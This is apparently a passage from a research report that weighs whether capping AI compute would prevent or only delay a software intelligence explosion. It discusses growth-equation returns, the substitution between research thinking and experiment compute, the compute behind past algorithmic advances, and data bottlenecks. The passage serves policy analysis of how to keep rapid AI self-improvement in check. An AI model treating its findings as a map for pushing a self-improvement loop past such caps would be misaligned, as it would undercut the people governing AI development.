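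The forecast is evidence that freezing compute would not be enough to prevent very fast progress, but it also suggests that a deeper cut could help by slowing progress down. If a run of the model produces three years of progress in one year, the same run with half the chips would take about 18 months. If "intelligence explosion" is used in the looser sense, which depends on how much progress happens in a short period, slowing progress enough would prevent one.

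### Why history may overstate what frozen chips can do

All the estimates of r come from periods when researchers' compute grew every year. Some of the improvements credited to their ideas may have depended on that growth. If so, freezing compute could lower r, a possibility the growth equation excludes by treating r as a constant.

Davidson and Houlden tried to correct for this. They made the same kinds of adjustment as Eth and Davidson, raising the r of 1.4 for computer vision to about 4 and then lowering it to 3 to account for the missing growth in experiments. They then cut it to 1.7 because researchers may have kept finding easy ideas that worked only on the larger machines that had just become available. They estimated the size of this cut by comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 9 months in data that included ever larger systems, but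 every 16 months when OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Finally, they lowered r to 1.2 to account for ideas getting scarcer by 2030.

Without the two corrections for frozen compute, the same steps would give an r of about 2.8. The freeze therefore accounts for most of the fall towards the threshold, even in a forecast that still expects very fast progress. If the corrections should have been a little larger, the middle estimate would be below 1, and freezing compute would probably prevent a runaway instead of delaying it.

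Reducing compute might lower r further. A review published by Epoch AI found that the largest past advances in algorithms took large amounts of compute to develop and test. A company that keeps its present machines can still run experiments at today's scale, but one that loses most of them may be unable to test whether an idea works in a large model.

At the other extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models research as depending on compute alone, replacing the researchers in Jones's equation with experiment compute. In this model, adding AI workers does not speed up progress, and if compute stops growing, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, whatever the values of λ and β. The paper applies the model to AI "time horizons", the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take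 people. Halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of time horizons. OpenAI's spending forecasts imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033, four years later than if compute kept growing at its past rate.

Whitfill and colleagues support their model with the finding that time horizons rose steadily with training compute within two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This shows that larger training runs produce more capable AI models, but not that extra research labour is useless, which is the assumption that separates their model from the others. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so their model is not evidence that a freeze would prevent one.

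### When delay lowers the chance

A cap that only delays an explosion may still make one less likely, because something else may stop the process first. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that AI research halts for a reason unrelated to how advanced AI has become, such as a war that closes chip factories. In the example with an r of 1.2, raising efficiency 1,000-fold takes 45 months with the present stock of chips, and the chance of getting that far is 67%. With half the chips, it takes 68 months, and the chance falls to 55%.

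Limiting resources does less to prevent an explosion if the obstacle depends on progress. Perhaps governments will step in after the first serious accident, and the accident will happen when AI reaches a certain level of ability. Halving the chips then delays both the accident and the response, and the chance of an explosion stays about the same. The same is true if the obstacle is a physical limit on how much software can improve. But a slower pace helps if the response takes a fixed time. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law can't stop a process that finishes in 18 months, but it can if limits on resources make the process last longer than two years.

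In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan makes a similar distinction about the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, some risk builds up with every month that a capable AI system is in use, and some comes with each step to a more capable one. Delay increases the first kind by adding months, but it also gives safety researchers more time, and what they learn reduces both kinds at every later level of capability. With Gan's illustrative numbers, one year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the later risk per month and per step by 64%. Whether delay makes AI development safer overall depends on which effect is larger. Much of the benefit disappears if the cap also covers the chips used for safety research and slows that research as much as everything else.

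If a pause stops research but lets companies keep buying chips, research will go faster when it resumes. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, and the last stretch of AI development, from automated coding to AI that outperforms the best experts in every field, takes 18 months at full speed. After a two-year pause at the start of that stretch, a company would have 16 times as many chips and do research four times as fast, so it would finish the stretch in about six and a half months. The pause would therefore delay the end by only about a year and make the final acceleration almost three times as fast. A cap on chips avoids this problem for as long as the cap lasts.

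### The premises still in doubt

Whether a cap prevents an explosion or only delays it depends largely on whether efficiency can make up for the shortage. In the standard model it can whenever r exceeds 1, because the model assumes that AI labour can always push research forward. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a forum post, argues that a large number of AI researchers could not test all their ideas on a limited number of chips. In that case a cap could limit the speed of research, to about 30 times the present pace in one example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The data do not yet settle the question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that labour can easily replace compute under one set of assumptions and hardly at all under another.

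The premise that the limit covers every source of improvement is also untested. The growth equation has only one stock of compute and one workforce, so it cannot represent a system that improves because of work done elsewhere.

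## Whether more thinking can replace experiments and data

In the growth equation, a developer can make up for a shortage of chips with extra thinking, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If extra thinking can replace most experiments, a cap on compute only slows the feedback loop. Otherwise, the cap eventually stops the acceleration, however many AI researchers the developer can run.

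### A formula for thinking and experiments

Economists describe trade-offs of this kind with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. Let K be the amount of thinking that people and AI systems put into research, and let E be the compute they use for experiments. With equal weights on the two, research output Y is

Y = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is close to 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. If σ is very high, they are almost interchangeable. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but Y approaches √(K·E) as σ approaches 1.

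Suppose K and E both start at 1, so Y is also 1. AI then raises K to 100 while a cap holds E at 1. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1/K + 1/E). Output rises to 2/1.01, or about 1.98, and no amount of thinking can raise it above 2. If σ is 2, the formula simplifies to Y = (½√K + ½√E)². Output then rises to about 30, and more thinking keeps raising it without limit.

| σ | Output at K = 100 | Output at K = 10,000 | Ceiling |
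|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

When σ is below 1, the ceiling on output is E × 2^(σ/(1−σ)), so halving E, the compute for experiments, halves the ceiling. With K at 100, halving E cuts output almost exactly in half if σ is 0.5, but by only 5% if σ is 2.

The ceiling also depends on the weight given to experiments. At a σ of 0.5, it equals 1 divided by that weight, so a weight of one tenth would allow a tenfold increase instead of the doubling allowed by a weight of one half. A weight of one tenth would roughly describe a single slow researcher with a whole data centre, who has far more chips than ideas to test on them.

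Putting Y in place of L in the growth equation gives the conditions for an explosion. If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one that r (λ/β) exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, research output levels off near its ceiling, and the growth rate of efficiency then falls as ideas get harder to find, as it would with a human staff of fixed size. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that a fixed human staff could then also set off an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

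At a σ of exactly 1, output has no ceiling, but the more weight experiments have, the higher r must be for an intelligence explosion. With equal weights on thinking and experiments, r has to exceed 2. Anson Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give compute a weight of about two thirds, their guess at its share of research spending, so r would have to exceed 3. Their estimate of r from the growth of OpenAI's staff, compute and efficiency is slightly below 1. Their estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are also below 3.

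A ceiling rules out a runaway process but not a burst of very fast progress. If σ is 0.83, the ceiling is about 32. If a developer also has practically unlimited AI thinking from the first day and λ is 0.6, progress becomes 8 times as fast (32^0.6 = 8), so a doubling of efficiency that would have taken six months takes about three weeks. With a β of 0.5, each later doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, but efficiency still grows 64-fold in about 13 months. The same growth would have taken more than eight years at the original level of research output. That might well count as an intelligence explosion in the looser sense of the term, so how much protection a cap on experiments gives depends on how far σ is below 1.

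### An estimate from four companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for research at leading AI companies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible shifts towards whichever input has become cheaper, and shifts further if one input can easily replace the other. If wages double relative to the price of compute, the cheapest mix contains 2^σ times as much compute per employee. They therefore plotted research compute per employee against the ratio of wages to compute prices, both on logarithmic scales, and took the slope as σ. They assumed that all the thinking came from humans, since AI contributed little to research before 2025.

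The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58, meaning that doubling wages relative to the price of compute led companies to use about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, thinking and compute replace each other easily.

The second version of the model accounts for the possibility that researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. Whitfill and Wu divided research compute by training compute, which gives the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. The estimate would be the same if researchers could always learn as much from models a thousandth of that size, because this would multiply every experiment count by the same factor. This version put σ at −0.10. The formula does not allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra thinking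 does not help without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because, relative to wages, a unit of compute became much cheaper while a large experiment became more expensive. As compute prices fell, companies bought so much more compute that its share of their research spending rose, as happens when σ is above 1. Experiments near the frontier cost more because models grew faster than compute prices fell. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as buyers do when σ is below 1 and they can't easily replace what they are buying.

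Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with parts of the data left out and with other methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | Observations | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
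| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wage levels used to correct for bias | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as similar throughout, but one change to the compute prices moves the first version's estimate of σ below 1, where output has a ceiling. With equal weights, the ceiling would be about 300 times the starting output, too high to matter until late in an explosion. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also compatible with a value below 1.

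The data are thin, and each observation is one company in one year. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and sites such as Glassdoor. The research compute figures are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu applied one ratio to every company in every year, based on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate suggests a very different split, with final training runs using only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, though the two sources may define training differently. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but could distort both estimates if it changed over time.

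The second version has the most serious problems. If research compute is always a third of training compute, one of the two inputs, the number of near-frontier experiments, never varies in the data. The analysis also uses training compute to explain a quantity that Whitfill and Wu calculated from training compute. This version fits the data almost perfectly, but for these reasons the close fit is weak evidence.

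The first version has better data, but taking training compute into account completely changed its result, which should not have happened if that version were correct. Companies may also have bought more chips for reasons unrelated to relative prices, such as a sudden inflow of investment, and the method would wrongly count that as substitution. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

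### Davidson's replies to the bottleneck objection

Before this estimate, sceptics of a software intelligence explosion relied on figures from other industries. One study of American manufacturing estimated σ between labour and capital at 0.7, which would limit AI research to about five times its present pace. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought replied to the sceptics in April 2025 with a rough note that converts such figures into maximum speeds. Estimates from across the economy imply maximum speeds between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

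Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies about twofold, whereas automated research could raise the ratio of thinking to compute by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise production around whatever they have most of. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. These are good reasons to doubt that 0.7 is right for AI, but they don't establish that the true figure is higher. The reorganisation might also require experiments on the same limited chips.

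The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The median guess was six times faster. If that is right, a ceiling of five times is too low, because better thinking alone would exceed it. But none of the eight has seen such a situation, and Ho and Whitfill note that there is very little data on how intelligence translates into research output.

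#### Smaller and cheaper experiments

Davidson's strongest reply is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and experiments take less compute as algorithms improve. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and also twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the CES formula, K and E then both rise in proportion to A, so research output does too, whatever the value of σ. The ceiling disappears, and an explosion again requires that r exceed 1.

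Sceptics can answer that experiments on models of a fixed ability become less useful as the best models improve. On this view, progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms do not increase that number, because developers use the savings to train more capable models. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments has fallen considerably over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If these experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it did not.

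That reply assumes that researchers' ideas produced the progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where past gains in efficiency came from by training small language models with older and newer methods. Most of the methods helped about equally at every size tested, and together they cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had an advantage over the older LSTM design that grew with scale. According to Epoch AI, the paper's curves imply that the transformer needed about 1/6 of the LSTM's compute in training runs of 10^15 operations, and 1/26 in runs 30 times larger.

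Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated the trend to the amount of compute that a typical notable model used in 2023, which was less than the largest models used. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, counted in doublings. If this is right, much of the measured progress came from applying a few ideas at ever larger scale, and it could have continued even while researchers were running short of large experiments. The steady progress that Davidson points to would then be poor evidence that researchers can do without large experiments. However, the extrapolation is long, covering about five orders of magnitude in compute.

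The same experiments also give some support to Davidson. The transformer was already clearly better in tiny training runs, so small experiments could have shown that it was a good idea, while understating how good. But small experiments would miss an idea that helps only at large scale. Anson Ho also reports for Epoch AI that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small models but not in large ones. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure whether small experiments could replace large ones.

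#### Better use of experiments

AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment. With plenty of thinking available, they could check every design for bugs, stop unpromising runs early and test only the best ideas. Today's AI agents have room to improve. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) gave agents research tasks on a simulated chip that replays recorded training runs. The agents spent only 52% of their chip time on work needed for the answer. Another 22% went to unnecessary work, and the chips sat idle for the remaining 26%. Telling the agents to hurry or to keep every chip busy did not solve the problem, but better software around them removed over 80% of the extra time.

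Eliminating all this waste would almost double the useful work the chips do, but a developer can make that gain only once. After that, as sceptics point out, each new discovery still takes more experiments than the last. Further gains have to come from choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments. Each AI or human decides what to test with 40 hours of chip time, and a separate coding agent runs the experiments. Because the budget is fixed, the comparison measures how well they choose, but not how far good choices can make up for fewer chips.

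The evaluation group METR (2026) gave AI agents the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Although the best programs finish in under two minutes, experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most agents' attempts, partly because the agents ran them inefficiently. But METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have let the agents find much larger improvements, which suggests that a lack of good ideas limited them more than a lack of chips. The best agents were competitive with human researchers only on budgets of up to about $3,000, roughly what it costs humans to make the program 1% faster.

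#### How fast research could become

Davidson also estimates σ by working backwards from the maximum speed of progress. If trillions of superintelligent researchers joined an AI company today, Davidson finds it implausible that software would improve less than 10 times as fast as now, and somewhat implausible that it would improve less than 30 times as fast. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought guessed, with a great deal of uncertainty, that progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast in a future with abundant AI labour. If their guesses are close to the maximum, σ lies between about 0.5 and 0.8 with equal weights, and Davidson's intuition about the maximum is too optimistic.

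Finally, some ways to improve AI need few large experiments, such as writing better software around a model. Davidson thinks only one such route has to work, because AI researchers will use whichever depends least on compute. That is true if the route can improve AI enough. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system with two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If each uses half the compute and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process.

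Davidson concludes that σ probably lies between 0.83 and 1. Values in that range imply similar research output until the amount of thinking has grown by several orders of magnitude, so a shortage of experiments would not prevent the early stages of an explosion. Davidson tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance of a very large explosion, defined as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware. In February 2026, Ho gave a similar amount of software progress in a year about a 15% chance, which is within Davidson's range even though Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks.

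### Experiments that could settle the question

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed three kinds of experiment. The first would measure how much software progress comes from better data by varying the data and the algorithms separately. The second would give groups of researchers compute budgets of random sizes and compare how much each group discovers. If groups with small budgets discover almost as much as groups with large ones, thinking can replace much of the compute. The third would check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

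They did not expect these experiments to resolve everything. Testing at the scale of the largest models takes enough compute to train one, which few organisations have. One reader of the essay doubted that the experiments would add much to existing machine learning research, and suggested studying what stops AI from doing particular research tasks.

The comparison of old and new designs by Gundlach and colleagues is a limited version of the third experiment. It covers models of up to about 30 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of today's leading models. Ho got the impression from talking to Gundlach that the team didn't have enough compute for larger tests. The team did not test better training data, and relied on estimates from other studies that they considered highly uncertain.

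The experiment with random budgets would measure σ most directly, but it was still only a proposal in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to give teams random amounts of both labour and compute, which they acknowledge would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents in place of human researchers. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling the staff alone would help very little but doubling both would help a lot, σ is probably low. Such a survey would collect opinions rather than measurements, but from people who make decisions about staff and compute every day.

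The agent tests by METR and by Pakhomov and colleagues measure how well AI uses chips, but neither varies thinking and compute independently. AI companies may already have the most relevant evidence, since they decide every week how to divide chips among their research teams.

### Data as a second bottleneck

Even if thinking can replace most experiments, AI researchers may run short of data. Beren Millidge, whom both Cunningham and colleagues and Epoch AI cite, argues that most of the progress credited to better algorithms has come from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, examples written by other models and material aimed at particular skills. If Millidge is right, a self-improving AI needs to keep producing better data as well as better programs.

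In mathematics and coding, more thinking can largely replace new data, because a model can train on its own answers that pass a check. Models can also learn by trial and error in simulated environments. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess this way in four hours of training.

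Davidson expects AI researchers to overcome a wider shortage of data by finding algorithms that learn more from less. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed, so learning can clearly be far more efficient. An AI that had mastered AI research, law and drug discovery would probably have a general ability to learn, and might need only a small amount of human data to enter a new field. This optimism has some historical support. One analysis of language models, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that most progress in algorithms had let developers get more out of the data they already had.

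Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, told Transformer that more efficient learning can't make up for data that do not exist. Running huge computing clusters, choosing research directions and making chips depend on knowledge that experts have never written down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, Reed thinks it would take months to collect enough recordings, and the first attempt to train on them would fail. He thinks such delays could stretch an AI takeoff over several more years.

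Companies that supply training data already face a shortage of experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for leading AI developers. To teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions, the company needs people who are very good at writing them, and few are available to hire. McIntyre warns that trying to expand too quickly produces worthless material. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to need enormous numbers of recorded examples of expert work in every field.

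These objections are stronger for some kinds of progress than for others. A feedback loop in AI research needs only the abilities that improve AI, so a shortage of data about law or surgery would not stop it. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in narrow, easily checked work than across the whole economy. Reed's argument is more serious for the loop itself, because AI research also depends on judgement that no program can check quickly. A program can immediately verify that new code runs, but testing whether a training method works in a large model still requires an experiment in which someone trains one.

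Generating much of this data also takes compute. Transformer reports some guesses that AI developers use around 20% of their compute to generate data. A cap on total compute would limit this use, but a cap on the size of training runs mostly would not. Ho raises the possibility that better training environments could drive an intelligence explosion without larger training runs. Buying data from experts takes money and time but few chips. AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and a limit on chips would not stop them from spending more.

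## How much computing power past advances in AI needed

Nobody has yet run the experiments that would show how well thinking can replace compute, but past research offers some indirect evidence. If compute had been capped while researchers were developing today's language models, they could not have tested some of their ideas, and others would have brought smaller gains.

### What a cap would have stopped

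*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both companies published detailed descriptions of their models. All 36 innovations concern pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and range from the transformer to ways of splitting a training run across thousands of chips.

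For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation used to train every model in the original paper, including versions trained only for comparison. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips. Training the models in the transformer paper took about 4×10^19 operations, on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100, a leading Nvidia chip of 2022.

Some innovations need fast hardware but very little computation. ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory over many chips, gives the same results as ordinary training, so its inventors didn't have to train whole models to check it. But they did need many chips, with a combined speed of about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of computation, mostly because they could be checked without training whole models.

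Among the other innovations, the computation required grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used roughly doubled each year. Performance per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase.

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap as strict as the training compute of GPT-2, about 2×10^21 operations, would have allowed about half of them. So would a cap of eight H100s, which could do that much computation in about a week at 40% of their top speed. Barnett therefore concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

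The result looks different when the innovations are sorted by date:

| Published | Innovations | Within a cap at GPT-2's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | 10 | 8 |
| 2020 to 2023 | 18 | 12 or 13 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The cap would have allowed most of the early innovations and none of the latest ones. The finding about eight H100s is weaker, because Barnett could determine the hardware's speed for only 23 innovations, none of them from 2024. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will need about 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress, though they would still be only a hundredth to a tenth of what the largest models of 2025 used.

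### What the count leaves out

Barnett's count gives every innovation the same weight, so the transformer counts as much as a method for storing numbers in eight bits. A cap that blocked only the transformer would have allowed 35 of the 36 innovations but still changed the course of the field.

The estimates also leave out much of the research. Papers usually describe the experiments that worked, not the ones that failed. Many ideas looked promising in one paper and were shown to work at large scale in another, or inside a company that published nothing, but Barnett's totals cover only the original paper. They also exclude innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept to themselves, which may have needed more compute. A cap might therefore have stopped more innovations than the count suggests.

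Researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to save it. Under a cap, they could have run smaller tests, abandoned poor ideas sooner, or spread the work over a longer period. Under one of Barnett's example budgets, 10^21 operations a month, the transformer experiments would have used 4% of one month's budget. The experiments behind DeepSeekMoE, a 2024 design that uses only part of the network for each word, would have taken about ten years, so its designers would have had to find a way to test it with much less compute.

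These figures are also hard to use for judging a cap, because they measure the computing power it took to develop an idea rather than the amount needed to benefit from it. For the transformer, these amounts are very different.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. If their fitted curves hold at the scale of 2017 models, the transformer needed only about 1/77 of the LSTM's compute to match its performance.

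The other innovation whose benefit grew with scale was a corrected rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Under a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model about five times larger and use only twice as much data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow about equally, roughly threefold each. The rules give similar results in small training runs but different results in large ones. This discovery also took a lot of compute. The DeepMind paper, known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced, used about 10^23 operations by Barnett's estimate, some 50 times GPT-2's training compute.

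Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation to 2023, for training runs of about 10^22 operations, breaks down as follows:

| Change | Reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 rule | 352-fold |
| 2020 rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
| All other innovations they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

In training runs of 10^16 operations, the total gain from researchers' discoveries may be only about 20-fold. Capping runs at that size would therefore have prevented most of the benefit, even if researchers had made all the same discoveries.

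In an earlier version of the paper, summarised in MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the share of the two scale-dependent changes was 91% rather than 88%, based on extrapolation to the larger training runs of 2025. The share is more certain than the total. If the difference between the slopes of the transformer and LSTM curves were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from about 500-fold to 36,000-fold, but the two changes would still account for most of it. A bigger worry is that few researchers have tried to train large LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers.

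The gains from the small innovations also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from each change separately, including the transformer. Multiplying these gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement in small models, but making all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. The total also leaves out the gains from better training data that Millidge describes in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025).

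#### What this does to estimates of the feedback loop

If much of the measured progress came from using the same ideas at larger scale, efficiency would have grown more slowly on a fixed amount of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates the difference from the earlier version of Gundlach's results. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold when measured at the amounts of compute actually used over that period, doubling about every 7 months. In training runs fixed at 10^18 operations, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

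Replacing a 7-month doubling time with a 13-month one would cut the simplest estimates of r, the returns to software research, almost in half. Davidson and Houlden had already made a correction of nearly the same size, from 3 to 1.7, using data on image recognition. That the two fields agree is some reason to trust their correction. But almost all of the 155-fold gain came from one invention, the transformer, without which progress at a fixed scale would have been far slower.

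Forethought also suggests that scale-dependence could make an explosion more likely. Each increase in compute may bring a new set of useful algorithms within reach, and nobody knows how rich the next set will be. An AI that began improving itself after another decade of growth in compute might find many methods that do not work at today's scale. In that case, a freeze before that growth would do more to prevent an explosion than a freeze after it.

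### Why a good idea can look useless on a small model

Sparse attention shows how a small test can mislead. An ordinary transformer compares each word in a text with all the words before it, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Sparse attention makes only some of these comparisons. This saves a lot of work in a long text, but in a short one it saves little and loses information the model could have used.

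*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) tested this and several other methods on small language models of two sizes. Each method's score is the amount of training the ordinary model needed divided by the amount the modified model needed to reach the same quality. A score of 2 means the method halves the training required, and a score of 0.5 means it doubles it.

| Method | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
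|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps the network's internal values in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the positions of words) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention (a faster way to do the same calculation) | 3.48 | 1.80 |

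On the smaller model, sparse attention nearly doubled the training needed, so a researcher limited to that size would probably have dropped it. On the larger model, it did about as well as the ordinary method. It may have done better, since its final error was lower than the ordinary model's. By the paper's definition, that should have given a score of at least 1.

Sanderson and colleagues call an advance compute-dependent if its benefit appears mainly at large scale, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale. Among the advances they classified from published results, the compute-dependent ones brought the largest gains. They estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, and that mixture-of-experts designs, which include DeepSeekMoE, cut it by a factor of 7 to 11. Layer normalisation and rotary embeddings, which they class as compute-independent,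 each cut it by a factor of about 1.7. They conclude that restricting hardware could slow progress but would not stop it, because researchers could keep finding compute-independent improvements.

Their experiments support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. The supposedly compute-independent methods helped the larger model less than the smaller one, and the three methods combined lost about half their advantage. If the gains kept shrinking with size, these methods would do little for large models. But the team tested only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend, and stopped training after 50,000 steps, although a full run of the larger model takes about 600,000.

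The classification also depends partly on judgement. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two other papers that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that grew with scale. Classifying mixture-of-experts as scale-dependent would make past progress look even more reliant on rising compute.

A cap on experiments can therefore keep researchers from discovering a good idea, as well as make it harder to test. The transformer already outperformed competing architectures in tiny training runs, but the Chinchilla rule might have gone unnoticed under a cap. If the cap had kept all training runs small, however, nobody would have needed the rule.

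### When better algorithms stop helping

The growth equation treats an improvement in algorithms as equivalent to more compute, whatever the size of the training run. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare this assumption with an extreme alternative. Let C now stand for an AI system's capability instead of compute, with A for the quality of its algorithms and T for its training compute. The usual assumption is C = A·T. The alternative is

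C = min(A, T)·T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms raise capability only until A equals T. After that, capability stays at T², however good the algorithms become.

| A | C = A·T, with T = 100 | C = min(A, T)·T, with T = 100 | C = min(A, T)·T, with T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

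With T fixed at 100, improving A from 100 to 1,000 does not raise capability. Doubling T then quadruples capability, because it also allows the use of algorithms that needed more compute. Under this formula, a cap on training compute would halt an intelligence explosion even if AI researchers kept making discoveries at an accelerating rate. This holds for any value of σ, which measures how easily thinking replaces experiments, because the cap limits the training of new models rather than the research.

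Cunningham and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, not an estimate. They accept Gundlach and colleagues' evidence that past advances helped more at larger scales, but that evidence does not show a point beyond which better algorithms stop helping. The transformer saved compute at every scale Gundlach and colleagues tested, and it saved more in larger runs.

They also suggest that researchers may have found large-scale methods because compute was growing. A company that expects to have ten times as many chips in two years will look for methods that work well at that scale, and has little reason to look for the best use of a small training run. While compute is scarce, nobody can test a method that needs a lot of it. Under a lasting cap, human or AI researchers would have good reason to search for methods that suit small runs, as some university laboratories already do, and rapid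 self-improvement might still be possible. Barnett likewise expects that strong caps could push research towards methods that need less compute.

This reply weakens forecasts that simply extend past gains to a world with a cap, but it doesn't show that good small-scale methods exist. University researchers have long had a motive to find them, yet the small models in Gundlach's experiments gained little from the past decade's methods, apart from the transformer. But an AI workforce far larger than today's pool of university researchers would search more thoroughly.

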